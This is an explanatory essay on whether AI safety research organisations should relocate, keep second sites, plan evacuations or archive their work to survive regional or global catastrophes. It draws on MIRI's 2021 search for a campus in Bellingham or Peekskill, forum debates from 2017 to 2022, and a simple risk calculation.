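# Should AI safety research organisations relocate to keep working through a catastrophe?

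## What would relocating against a catastrophe involve?

AI safety research is meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Capabilities research instead makes AI systems more powerful, and the same companies often do both. The organisations dedicated to AI safety are small and together probably employ one or two thousand people worldwide. Many of the best known are based in or near San Francisco and London.

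An earthquake, a war or an epidemic in one of those places could kill or scatter much of the staff, close the offices, and cut the survivors off from the computers they use for experiments. Some people in the field have therefore proposed moving researchers somewhere safer, or at least preparing to. The fullest record of a search for a new location comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group in Berkeley, California. The more ambitious proposals are meant for a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, that kills many millions or disrupts society worldwide.

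### Where the field works

A hub here means a city or region that holds many of a field's organisations and people. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, places most of the field's talent in five cities: San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. It gives Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge an honourable mention. The post gives no numbers, and there seems to be no public survey of AI safety staff by city. The available figures are scattered and cover particular buildings, employers and programmes.

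Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, rents desks and meeting rooms to other groups and runs its own training programmes. Constellation's *Events Coordinator*, a job advertisement that was online in April 2026, reports that over 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations use the workspace each week, and that hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits over the year. An older advertisement, Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, gives a figure of over 100 people a week, on four floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley. If the guess that the field has one or two thousand staff is about right, between a tenth and a fifth of them work at one address in an ordinary week. The comparison is loose, because Constellation also hosts academics and company employees whom a headcount of dedicated organisations would miss.

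FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs a second shared office in Berkeley and has advertised for a *Co-working Space Manager* to work there five days a week. London has a similar centre, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which houses small organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, several training programmes for new researchers, and many individuals who work alone or for employers elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 to keep LISA running.

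Job advertisements show a similar pattern. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Public institutions, mostly American and British, posted 386 of them, including 215 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body in London. Six AI companies posted 645, including 253 from Anthropic, whose headquarters are in San Francisco. These figures show which employers dominate advertised hiring, but they are a poor guide to how many staff work in each place, because one posting can cover several hires and many jobs never reach a public board.

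Employers also draw new staff to San Francisco. OpenAI's vacancy for a *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, a job on the safety of AI systems that act on their own, requires three days a week in the San Francisco office and offers help with moving there. Mox, a shared office in San Francisco, reported in its planning notes for 2026 that METR, which measures what AI models can do, was considering offices very close to the major AI companies. That would be the opposite of the relocation discussed here, though the account is second-hand and METR may have decided otherwise.

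Some evidence suggests that the field is not concentrated in a few places. *AI safety*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts research articles by institution. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most from 2019 to 2024, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, both in Beijing. The Technical University of Munich published 340. *AI Safety Organisations*, a directory by a small project called Failure First, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries. AI safety draws many of its recruits from the wider effective altruism community, and Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found only 6.7% of respondents in London, 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 3.8% in Washington, with a majority living outside the major hubs.

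All of this narrows the claim of concentration but doesn't refute it. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* defines the field broadly, including clusters of work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which are worthwhile subjects but not the ones that relocation proposals aim to save. The Failure First directory lists at least one company whose safety mission its compilers could not confirm. Elsey and Moss surveyed students, donors and sympathisers as well as people who do the work. The concentration is therefore real for a narrower group, the dedicated organisations concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, but nobody can say with confidence whether the five cities hold 60% or 90% of their staff.

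Some people in the field want to spread it out for reasons unrelated to disaster. *There should be more AI safety hubs* argues that mid-career professionals often cannot move, that founders need peers nearby, and that too much closeness leads to groupthink. It also gives counterarguments, including the cost of starting a hub, the shortage of people able to run one, and the benefits of researchers working near one another. A few more hubs would also make the field less vulnerable to the loss of any one city.

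### What the organisations do

How much a researcher would lose by moving, or in a collapse they survived, depends on the kind of work they do. The tracks at MATS (2026), a fellowship that places about 120 new researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort, are a useful way to divide this work. Applicants choose among tracks that include theory, empirical research, and policy and strategy.

Theoretical researchers use mathematics and argument to work out what an AI system with given goals would do. A typical problem is to state the conditions under which a system pursuing some goal would still let its operators switch it off. These researchers need little besides time, colleagues and the existing literature, so they could relocate without moving much equipment.

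Experimental work studies AI models that already exist. Researchers build tests that show whether a model deceives its users or takes harmful actions, change its training or add monitoring, and test again. The OpenAI vacancy describes this kind of work, which needs a trained model, specialised processors and a steady supply of electricity. The *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme at Constellation, allows about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, nearly twice the $8,400 a month it pays the fellow. Most groups rent computing from data centres far from their own offices. The destruction of an office in Berkeley would therefore leave the processors intact, but a long power or network failure would stop experiments wherever it reached. Researchers also need access to the models. The most capable ones belong to companies that guard them closely, and almost half of the companies'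 vacancies in the job-board analysis call for information security skills.

Policy researchers study what governments and companies should do about AI, and advise them. GovAI, a research institute, gives examples of research questions in its annual report for 2025, including which AI capabilities experts think would raise biological risks, what data governments need to understand AI's economic effects, and why American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. It also advises AI companies and government bodies on request. These researchers can write papers with just a laptop, but their work depends on a functioning state that might read it.

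The job board gives a rough idea of the proportions. It tags 43% of postings with research, 24.4% with policy and 20.7% with software engineering, and many postings have more than one tag. The research tag covers both theory and experiment, but nearly half of the software engineering postings also list research skills, which suggests that a good deal of the field's research needs computers.

### Five possible responses

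An organisation that takes the danger seriously has several options, and they differ in what it must do before anything happens.

Permanent relocation means moving the staff and the main office to a safer place. The expense, the resignations and the lost contact with colleagues all come at the start, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens. In return, the staff need no warning, because they already live in the safer place.

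A second site is an office in another region, in use or ready for use, kept so that the organisation can survive the loss of the first. It can be anything from a fully staffed branch to a few rented rooms with copies of the files. An office opened for hiring or for meetings with officials may serve, but only if the people there could carry on alone. They would need the data, the passwords, and somebody with the authority to sign contracts and pay salaries. GovAI ran fellowship cohorts in both Washington and London in 2025 for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and an organisation that already works in two places like this has less to set up.

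Under an evacuation plan, staff stay where they are until an evacuation trigger occurs. This is an event they have agreed in advance will make them leave, such as the use of a nuclear weapon in war. Somebody has to watch for the trigger, and the staff need a destination that will admit them, a way to get there while others are also trying to leave, and a rule for coming home if the danger passes. The plan is useless against anything that arrives without notice, such as an earthquake.

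A haven is a stocked, partly self-sufficient settlement meant to let researchers live and work after a collapse. Unlike an office in a quiet town, it does not depend on the surrounding economy, so its builders must provide food, water, power and medical care for a long period, as well as the means to do research.

The cheapest response is to archive the research without relocating the researchers. An organisation would store papers, code, data and perhaps trained models in several durable forms and places, in the hope that later readers find them, understand them and have a use for them. That is a lot to hope for, because much of what a research group knows, such as which approaches it tried and dropped, never gets into its papers.

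Nothing prevents an organisation from combining these. A group could stay in Berkeley, keep an archive abroad and agree on a trigger for leaving.

### Three different aims

People who discuss relocation often mean different things by success.

One aim of relocating is to keep staff alive. The natural unit for measuring this benefit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. As an illustration, if a move lowered each person's risk by 100 micromorts a year, a staff of 50 would avoid 5,000 micromorts a year, or one expected death every 200 years. Whatever the true figure, this benefit has nothing to do with AI, since any 50 people who made the same move would gain as much.

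Another aim is to keep an organisation running through a regional disaster. Businesses call this continuity planning. It succeeds if, within days or weeks, the organisation can find its people, open its files, pay its bills and continue its projects. The plan assumes that the rest of the world is intact, with working banks, airports and data centres a few hundred kilometres away.

The most ambitious aim is to keep a line of research alive after a collapse. This requires that some people who understand the work survive, with the resources to live and continue it, in a world where the work still has a point. Because the aim is to protect the field, no particular organisation has to survive, or even most of its staff. If Berkeley were gone and a capable group in Singapore carried on with the same problems, the research would have survived, and it would matter little that the Berkeley group had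 no plan.

A single measure can serve one of these aims and do nothing for the others. A researcher who flies to New Zealand at the first sign of war has protected herself and her family, but the organisation she left may fold within a month. A branch office in Boston would keep a Californian organisation running after an earthquake, but might well be destroyed in the same nuclear war as the headquarters. An archive could in principle preserve a line of research after everyone who wrote it had died. Keeping a few dozen people safe is a good aim, but a plan that would achieve only that should be defended on those grounds, and it is easy to argue instead that the future of humanity may depend on their work.

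### What distance can do

Catastrophes differ in how far their effects reach, and so in what anyone gains by being somewhere else.

Regional disasters are the easiest to avoid by relocating. A major earthquake on the Hayward Fault, which runs through Berkeley, would wreck offices and homes around the bay but leave Sacramento largely standing. Serious civil unrest might shut down one city or country while neighbouring ones function normally. An organisation could avoid the earthquake by moving a few hundred kilometres, and might avoid the unrest by crossing a border. The field as a whole already has some protection, because it has organisations in both San Francisco and London, and no earthquake would damage both cities.

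Nuclear war and severe pandemics would have global but uneven effects. In a nuclear war, blast, fire and fallout would be worst near targets, and much would depend on which countries were fighting. The field's spread over two continents offers much less protection than it appears to, because San Francisco, Washington and London lie in two allied nuclear powers and one war could strike all three. The distance between two sites is only a rough guide to whether the same event would reach both. Places far from any target would also face hunger, to varying degrees, if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and cut harvests for years, a disputed prediction known as nuclear winter. In a pandemic, islands have an advantage because their governments can more easily close the borders. A remote cabin offers less protection if its owner still visits a crowded supermarket every week.

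Constellation says it works to reduce three global risks: permanent loss of human control to AI systems, mass casualties or human extinction, and the lock-in of large authoritarian regimes. Relocation would mainly help with mass casualties short of extinction. It would offer no refuge from a loss of control, because hostile AI systems that had taken over could presumably reach a rural office as easily as an urban one. It might help individuals escape an authoritarian regime that held only part of the world, but it would do little against one that held all of it.

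So relocation would not protect researchers from most of the dangers that AI safety research exists to prevent. An engineered pandemic is an exception, because a pathogen designed with an AI system would spread from person to person like any other disease. An island with a closed border would have the same advantage against it as against a natural pathogen.

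## What have organisations in the field said and decided?

MIRI spent most of a year considering whether to leave Berkeley. In May 2021 it announced that it would very probably go, and in June it decided to stay. Nuclear attack came up early, as one item on a long list, but MIRI left it out of the criteria it later published. MIRI was therefore mainly looking for a quiet, pleasant place to do research, so its experience is good evidence of how hard such a move is but not of whether the risk of a catastrophe would justify one.

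Most discussion of catastrophe took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, and came mostly from individuals who weren't speaking for an organisation.

### The 2020 debate about leaving the Bay Area

MIRI is part of what its members call the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well and often worried about AI. Many of them met through LessWrong, and some moved to Berkeley because MIRI was there. In 2020 the pandemic let most of them work from anywhere, and wildfires, blackouts, high rents and fear of political unrest gave them reasons to leave. In September a LessWrong post started a discussion about whether Berkeley was still the right place for the community, which continued into November.

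During that discussion, a MIRI employee said that the institute was seriously considering leaving, perhaps for another country, most likely Canada. It was looking at New Hampshire, other parts of the north-eastern United States, and the area around Toronto, among other places. The employee added that MIRI had no firm plan and might well stay, but that people choosing where to live should not count on it staying.

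The employee also listed the factors that staff were discussing. Most were ordinary, such as the cost of living, air quality, reliable electricity, ease of immigration, the weather, and the loss of nearby friends and colleagues. Another was the tail risk, or small chance, that things would suddenly get much worse. The employee gave nuclear attacks and a sudden change in how acceptable people find violence as examples. This seems to be the closest that MIRI came in public to giving nuclear war as a reason to move. The employee did not rank the factors, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight this one carried.

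The main argument for staying was recruitment. One participant, who was critical of living in the Bay Area, still thought MIRI could persuade a top programmer to move there far more easily than to Phoenix or Montevideo. Professors at Berkeley and Stanford were close by, and a curious reader of LessWrong was more likely to live in the Bay Area than in any other place the community might choose. The same participant suggested that people who wanted to leave together could copy the Free State Project, which collected pledges from libertarians to move to New Hampshire that became binding only when the total reached 20,000, as it eventually did. He thought 50 pledges might be enough for the rationalists.

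Another MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, summed up the debate in November and recommended that both the community and MIRI stay. The employee estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived around the bay, based on a count of about 38 shared houses with five people each and a guess that as many people again lived outside those houses. Friendships and jobs connected the community, and MIRI shared staff and administration with neighbouring organisations, so it could not easily leave alone. The employee and some housemates had gone through everyone they knew and named five people who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

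This was an internal guess, and nobody had asked the people concerned. Still, it identified a problem that a list of towns and house prices would miss. An organisation that moves by itself leaves behind the people it talks to every week, and whether they follow depends on where it goes. The November summary therefore favoured Boston if the group had to leave California and Oxford if it had to leave the country, because both already had people, universities and jobs.

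The same summary expressed scepticism about safety as a reason to move. Its author thought widespread political violence in the United States very unlikely, doubted that the countryside would be safer if it came, and considered a car and a passport sufficient preparation. The author thought only the expectation of a nuclear attack would justify leaving cities altogether, and considered such an attack far less likely because no country had used nuclear weapons against an enemy since 1945. A reader objected that there had been many close calls. The author called the objection reasonable and added it to the text, but did not change the recommendation. The record since 1945 is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only look back on such a record if they live in a world where the worst didn't happen.

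Some participants worried more about timing. One argued that anyone who expects their country to collapse within ten years should leave at once, because nobody can plan to leave one month before the collapse. Another, a former MIRI employee, put the chance that MIRI would stay at more than half, but feared that the Bay Area would get worse month by month after the community had missed its best chance to move together. He then partly moderated this view, noting that 80,000 Hours had already left the Bay Area and done well in another hub, and that other groups could also leave one at a time.

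Smaller hubs also matter for catastrophe planning, though hardly anyone in the debate was thinking about that. If they already exist, an organisation that leaves can move to a place where others in the field already work.

### What MIRI was looking for

In *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, posted on LessWrong in May 2021, MIRI said it would move "with high probability" and would likely make a decision within six weeks. It asked readers for opinions on the leading candidates and for tips about property. MIRI wanted what it called a proto-campus, with one or more buildings and the room and legal permission to build more. The site had to be far enough from a city to be calm, but close enough to reach the city's restaurants and people by car. It needed at least 20 acres (8 hectares), preferably 50 or more, and researchers had to be able to start work there without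 six months of preparation.

MIRI mainly wanted a place where researchers could "think unusually clearly and well". It wanted woods and paths for long conversations, and neighbours whose attitudes would do its staff no harm. It worried about places where people would think it silly to try to save the world. Its second priority was a town that was good to live in, including affordable housing, walkable streets, low crime and a culture friendly to gay and transgender people. Lastly, it wanted a place that partners, friends and possible recruits would like, with work for partners and easy access for visiting colleagues from the Bay Area.

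Several of these criteria concerned safety from disorder. MIRI asked whether a place would feel safe and free of distraction if the country, the world or Twitter suddenly became more chaotic. It wanted to avoid areas prone to riots or political violence, now or later, and governments that might turn against technologists within six months or ten years. It was open to other countries, including Canada, if a revolt against technology companies or the rich seemed unlikely there. It also preferred a high but stable tax rate to a low one that might jump.

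These are real concerns about resilience, but they relate to regional disasters and partly to staff comfort. The question about chaos came under whether a place was good for thinking. Nuclear war, pandemics and the collapse of food supplies did not come up. An organisation preparing for those would have asked about distance from military targets, prevailing winds, local farms, water and whether a border could be closed. It would also have reconsidered some of what MIRI asked for, such as a big city within driving distance.

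The candidates MIRI chose make it hard to believe that catastrophe mattered more to it in private than the published list suggests. It is still possible, since somebody at MIRI had mentioned nuclear attack only months before.

### Bellingham and Peekskill

MIRI's staff and helpers spent hundreds of hours narrowing long lists of places to about 30 promising parts of the United States. The choice then depended largely on what property was available. In Madison, Wisconsin, which people had recommended, MIRI found nothing suitable for sale that was not falling apart. It also liked the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, the area around Austin, Texas, and Reno, Nevada, but found no campus in any of them. It found campuses in two other places.

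Bellingham, in Washington state, is a coastal town of about 90,000 people between Seattle and Vancouver. The site there was in a wet, quiet forest full of trails. Homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley, and a small airport had direct flights to Oakland several times a week. The drawbacks were cloudy weather, with only about 35% of possible sunshine hours, and little work outside the service industry.

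Peekskill is a town of about 24,000 on the Hudson River, 65 to 75 minutes by train from New York City. Its possible sites needed less building work, and MIRI was more interested in being near New York than near Seattle. It imagined a string of rationalist communities along the railway line, from very rural to very urban. But taxes were higher, the town was duller than Bellingham, and the surrounding woods had many ticks, which carry Lyme disease. MIRI asked its readers many questions about the disease, including how common lasting symptoms are, whether anyone can clear ticks from an area, and how soon a vaccine might arrive.

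*MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* gives about a 50% chance that MIRI would choose the Peekskill or Bellingham area or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance that it would give up on a campus and take ordinary offices in a city such as Reno. These estimates leave no chance of staying in Berkeley, so they were presumably conditional on MIRI moving somewhere. If they were not, they proved badly wrong within two months.

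MIRI wanted Peekskill because it is near New York. A group that feared nuclear war above all would probably not have put the town near the top of its list. Peekskill is probably far enough from Manhattan to escape the blast of a bomb there, but it depends on the city for work, transport and much else, and millions of people would try to flee towards it.

### What the commenters said

Many readers responded, and the most consequential warning was about hiring. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, who was speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from a major city. The commenter feared that this would seriously damage MIRI's ability to recruit good people, arguably what it most needed to do. People with working partners would be the hardest to attract, because both partners need to find jobs and large cities have more of them. Academics call this the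 two-body problem. The commenter acknowledged that remote work might be easing it.

Others thought that Peekskill avoided the problem, because staff could live in New York and take nearly empty trains out while other commuters travelled in. People who had lived that far from the city were less sure. They said that a train journey of about an hour to Grand Central station becomes two hours or more with the trips to the station and across the city. Another commenter on *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* thought that a move to the country might be justified despite the harm to recruitment, but that MIRI had said too little about that harm in its explanations.

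One participant objected that a research institute in the woods might suit one plan very well but leave MIRI with fewer options if that plan turned out to be wrong. MIRI later gave a very similar reason for staying.

Some of the most useful information came from people who might have to move. One person with severe seasonal depression, who expected to take part in the move, estimated that if MIRI went to the Seattle area, there was about a 40% chance they would give up and leave within a year or two. They had said little about this to avoid complicating the decision for everyone else. In an organisation as small as MIRI, a few such cases could undo much of the benefit of moving. The people running a search can easily miss these cases if they ask staff about towns but not about their own difficulties.

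### Why MIRI decided to stay

In June 2021, Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member who had coordinated the search, announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to leave came up. The main reason was that MIRI had become less sure what it would be doing in the future since its December 2020 strategy update. It did not want to take on a large burden at the start based on a guess about what it would look like two or five years later.

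MIRI had also become less keen on the towns it favoured. Bellingham now seemed too isolated, and MIRI worried more than before about its dark winters. The area around Peekskill has one of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and MIRI thought the risk of lasting disability might be reason enough to stay away. It was still looking into this when it ended the search. Borgeson presented these objections as secondary, and they probably were, since MIRI had other candidates and could have kept looking.

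These reasons have little to do with catastrophe. MIRI gave up a plan to improve its researchers' working lives because the plan was expensive and it no longer knew what those researchers would be working on. It did not announce that it thought war unlikely, or that a safer office would have been useless after one. The decision is therefore not good evidence against moving for safety, nor does the search show that AI safety organisations have taken the danger of war seriously.

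The reasoning about cost also applies to a move made for safety. Whether a permanent move is worthwhile depends on the organisation's future as well as the world's. Small research organisations change often, and one that may have different staff, methods or goals in three years will get less from a campus built for its present needs. This matters less as the danger grows, and an organisation that was frightened enough would move anyway. MIRI was evidently not that frightened in 2021, or at least not of a danger that moving to Bellingham or Peekskill could have reduced.

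MIRI had willing staff, a board member in charge of the search, months of preparation and a lot of free advice, but it still found no site it was prepared to buy. Its requirements were unusually demanding, and an organisation content to rent an office in Boston would have had a much easier time. But a group that began searching only after a war had started would face far worse conditions.

MIRI also said that over the following year it would experiment with relying less on its Berkeley base, and that it expected some staff to live and work elsewhere. It did not present this as a precaution, but an organisation with people in several cities is less likely to lose all of them at once, and it learns how to work without a shared office. Having a few remote employees is a step towards a second site, and it does not require buying land.

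### MIRI's later change of purpose

The strategic uncertainty turned out to be justified. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and had turned to policy and communication. Its priority became an international agreement to halt the development of more advanced AI, which it hoped to achieve by persuading governments and the public.

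This changed what MIRI needed from a location. The argument for a forest campus was that it would help a small number of theorists think. People who brief officials and talk to journalists need to be near them, or at least near a good airport, and they need to hire people with political experience, few of whom live in Bellingham. If MIRI had bought 50 acres of woodland in 2021, it would probably have found the site inconvenient within three years. That judgment relies on hindsight, and MIRI kept some researchers who might have liked the site, but its caution about paying up front looks sensible.

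The change also weakened any case for moving MIRI to survive a global catastrophe. A campaign for an international treaty needs governments that can negotiate and enforce one, and ongoing AI development for the treaty to stop. A war bad enough to require a refuge might leave neither. Some of MIRI's people would still have knowledge worth preserving, but that is a much stronger argument for protecting particular researchers and papers than for protecting the institute as it now works.

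### Catastrophe as a subject in its own right

In January 2017, more than three years before the Berkeley debate, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for collaborators on a study of whether war in the United States or Britain could disrupt effective altruist organisations within the next ten years. The member wanted the movement to withstand disasters, considered war the largest threat to it, and had found nobody else collecting the data. Because the work was at an early stage, the member gave almost no details and asked interested people to write privately. Several commenters replied that they needed to know more before they could tell whether they were interested.

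The thread's author gave no estimate, but some of the replies were good. One commenter thought emigrating was a large sacrifice to make for nuclear risk alone and recommended living in the suburbs, where housing is usually cheaper and a direct hit less likely. He had already moved to a suburb himself. Another doubted that preserving the movement was the right goal, and suggested asking instead what would stop people from cooperating after a disaster and looking for solutions that would also work for other groups. A third pointed out that a war in the countries where most effective altruists live would end much of their work on global health, since few people would have the means or the will to help strangers far away. This commenter thought that helping civilisation recover would then be more promising, and that cheap measures such as storing copies of important books and websites might help.

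By the end of the thread, the author was talking about founding an organisation to identify such risks and plan for them, if someone would fund it. The idea of continuity planning for the whole movement, rather than for one office, is therefore at least nine years old. The thread gave AI safety no special attention.

Interest returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Adamson (2022) wrote a guide for individuals on surviving nuclear war, last updated that March, which covers shelter, fallout, stored food and when to leave. Adamson lived in Berkeley and planned to run to a nearby underground railway tunnel if missiles were on the way.

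A commenter on the guide argued that organisations should relocate permanently to a place much less likely to be a target, such as the Canadian city of Kitchener or an American town of 10,000 to 20,000 people. Leaving at the last moment would fail, the commenter argued, because roads would be jammed, flights would be full, and airports are in large cities. Leaving whenever the danger rose would mean leaving repeatedly, with no clear signal to act on. If a war began by accident, there would be no warning, and the Bay Area would be "gone in a flash", along with MIRI and, by the commenter's guess, three-quarters of the alignment community.

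This is the most explicit public argument for moving AI safety researchers out of the way of a nuclear war, and it is one paragraph of a forum comment. The three-quarters figure has no source and is doubtful for a field with so many people in London and elsewhere. The commenter did not discuss how moving would affect the organisations. MIRI had heard a year earlier that Peekskill, with 24,000 people and a railway to New York, was too remote for recruitment, and a town half that size with no such railway would presumably be worse. Kitchener is a more serious suggestion because it is about 100 kilometres from Toronto, in the region that MIRI had considered in 2020, and has universities and technology companies nearby.

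The replies were cautious. One reader said that leaving could still work if people acted weeks or months ahead, and another said that the danger did not yet justify evacuation for somebody living in the United States. A third asked how anyone who had left would know when to come back, since the disadvantages of being away would keep growing. In a separate discussion at the end of February 2022, a participant again wished that MIRI would leave Berkeley, and suggested that its staff might at least take a holiday outside the city. MIRI does not seem to have answered publicly in either discussion.

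That autumn, after Russia had begun to mobilise reservists, *What to do if a nuclear weapon is used in Ukraine?* discussed personal plans and then raised questions for organisations and movements. It asked whether effective altruism had enough people in countries that a war would probably spare, and whether they could carry on most of the work if the main hubs were gone. It also asked how the surviving groups would communicate, and whether anyone could organise a quick evacuation of members when a first nuclear weapon went off. The post said that no nuclear strike was expected for at least a couple of months, and that this was enough time to plan something. It offered no answers, and the commenters discussed warning signs and whether Montana, which has many missile silos, would be a wise place to hide.

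They were still the right questions, and an AI safety organisation could ask them of itself with few changes. Its managers can find out in an afternoon whether staff in a London or Singapore office could continue without Berkeley.

Most of the discussion in 2022 was about individuals planning to leave their cities, although one proposal that year recommended havens and archives. The emphasis on personal safety drew criticism. A commenter on *overreacting to current events can be very costly* did not object to people trying to survive, but found the overall effect odd in a community devoted to helping others and suspected a blind spot. The commenter thought that anything that lowers the risk for one person probably has a counterpart that would lower it for thousands. Another participant responded to this line of criticism by pointing out that nuclear weapons policy is unusually closed to public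 influence and awkward to discuss openly. That explains why few of them tried to prevent a war, but not why they gave so little thought to protecting other people if one came.

### What outsiders can know about other organisations' plans

MIRI is unusual in having publicly discussed its location. Most employers regard where they are based as an internal matter, and what they publish about it generally concerns recruitment.

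A continuity plan is more sensitive than a list of possible towns. A useful one records who holds the authority, the files and the passwords, and an AI company's plan would also have to cover how to protect its models during an emergency. This information would help a thief, so Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have good reasons to keep any such plans private. Smaller groups such as METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, have good reasons to do the same.

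If an organisation hasn't published a plan, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one. It may have a careful plan, an old one that nobody has opened since the pandemic, or none. A published plan wouldn't prove much either unless the staff had tested it, for instance by running the organisation for a week without its main office.

Funders are better placed than the public to find out how ready the field is. They could ask the groups they support, in confidence, who would take over if the main office were lost and whether anyone has tested the arrangement. Asking would take little effort, and funders would learn more from the answers than anyone has from several years of forum threads.

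## Would the research still matter, and could it be done, after a catastrophe?

The answer depends mostly on how long the catastrophe interrupts AI development. If development stopped for ten or twenty years, many surviving researchers would still be of working age when it resumed, and their knowledge might well be useful. If recovery took a century, they would all be dead, and only their writings and the people they had taught could help. Either way, somebody would have to keep the work going, and much of today's AI safety research is very hard to do without large computers.

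### The argument for preserving the research

The proposal for havens and archives that appeared on LessWrong in 2022 contains a short version of the argument. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A global catastrophe could happen before anyone builds AI systems capable enough to threaten humanity.
2. It would set back capabilities research, which needs chips, power and capital, more than alignment research, some of which needs only people and paper.
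3. Civilisation would recover and eventually build advanced AI.
4. Surviving researchers, or people who learned from them, would make that later attempt safer.

The proposal's author called it a shallow dive and gave little evidence for any of these steps. The chance that a catastrophe comes first depends mainly on the risk of wars and pandemics, and one can examine the rest of the argument without estimating that chance.

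The benefit of saving the research is a product of several uncertain quantities. Let *c* be the chance that a catastrophe halts AI development before the dangerous systems arrive, and *r* the chance that civilisation then recovers. Let *s* be the chance that a group's preparations make the difference between its line of research surviving and dying out. Finally, let *d* be the amount by which the surviving research would lower the risk of disaster from the AI that people eventually build. The preparations then lower the overall risk by

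*c × r × s × d*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 5%, *r* is 90%, *s* is 10% and *d* is one percentage point. The preparations would then lower the risk by 0.0045 percentage points, or about 1 in 22,000. A reduction of that size matters a lot when the risk is human extinction. But nobody has measured *s* or *d*. If *d* were a hundredth of a percentage point, which seems quite possible, the benefit would fall to about 1 in 2.2 million.

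This calculation leaves out whether a catastrophe would make AI safer overall. Saving the research can be worthwhile even if the catastrophe makes everything else about the later attempt worse. The claim that capabilities research would suffer more matters only because it affects how much time the survivors would have, and so how large *d* could be.

### Would capabilities research suffer more?

A catastrophe would probably interrupt the development of the largest AI models. Training one takes tens of thousands of advanced processors or more, as much electricity as a small city, and a lot of money. One company in Taiwan makes most of the processors, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. A war that disrupted either company could stop the supply of new processors for years while the old ones wore out. A theorist in the same war might lose colleagues and a salary but could still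 do mathematics. A commenter on the 2022 proposal added that a much smaller population would run fewer AI projects, with less pressure to race.

Delay would also ease the shortage of time that led MIRI to turn away from alignment research, provided people used the extra decades for that research.

AI safety research might not be feasible after a global catastrophe, because it depends on rich donors and AI companies, and both would have much less to spend. In one online discussion, a participant said that safety research needs supercomputers less than capabilities research does. The reply was that a long loss of industry would make most safety work infeasible too, because society could support far fewer researchers and those who remained would "just be doing math on paper".

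War can also speed up technical research. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) describes how the American government awarded research contracts to firms and universities during the Second World War, and how this investment later increased employment and company formation in high-technology clusters. A government that still had working data centres after a nuclear exchange might well put them to military use, and it would have little patience for researchers who wanted to go slowly.

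There are also far more people who know how to build large AI models than who specialise in making them safe. If the safety field has one or two thousand staff, a catastrophe that killed nine-tenths of people at random would leave one or two hundred of them, probably alongside thousands of engineers with experience of building AI. The engineers' knowledge may also be easier to pass on. A participant in a later discussion thought the most important algorithms would fit into a small book, if readers were prepared to do a lot of work to implement them.

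The claim holds up well for hardware, but badly for money and people. If a catastrophe destroyed chip production but left universities and governments working, alignment theorists could gain on capabilities researchers for a decade or more. If it destroyed universities too, both kinds of research would stop, and it is hard to say which would restart first.

### Would civilisation build advanced AI again?

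In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left eight million. This is one person's judgement about something that has never happened. It has some support, because books and tools would survive in great numbers and many people know how to farm or improvise a power supply. A serious objection is that survivors would have to industrialise again after their predecessors had used up the most accessible fuel and ore.

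The post is mainly about a different danger from the one relocation proposals address. Its author considers a world that has already built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and has come through safely. A war or pandemic then sets technology back by at least 100 years. The survivors' descendants would have to develop advanced AI again and face the same dangers. The author calls this added danger Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

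In the simplest version, *p* is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some permanently terrible outcome, during one passage through this dangerous period. For a civilisation that gets through, *q* is the chance of a setback that forces it to start again. With at most one setback, and the same danger each time, the total risk is

*p + (1 − p) × q × p*

The author takes 17% for *p*, from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly one in six for all existential risks this century, and assumes 10% for *q*. The possibility of a setback raises the total to about 18.4%. If setbacks can happen repeatedly, the total is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*), or about 18.5%. The increase is modest overall but large for some causes. Ord put the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. A 5% chance of a war that forces a restart, combined with a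 10% risk in the second attempt, would add 0.5 percentage points.

A catastrophe before advanced AI would delay the danger from AI and change the conditions in which people faced it. They would not be repeating a danger they had already survived, so the formula for total risk doesn't apply here. The questions about what survivors would know and how well they would govern themselves still apply.

Some objections to the post are also weaker if the catastrophe comes before human-level AI and robots. One commenter doubted that a pandemic could set back a world that had them, because machines do not catch diseases and a few of them could preserve expertise in almost every field.

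Another commenter's objection applies to both cases. The difficulty of alignment may be a fixed fact that people don't know yet, rather than a matter of luck each time. Later developers will not need the old research if alignment is easy, and it will not save them if alignment is impossible with any method people could find. Preserved research makes a difference only if the problem is hard but soluble, and if the part that survives is one that later developers would otherwise have missed. This lowers *d*, though it lowers the value of alignment research today for the same reason.

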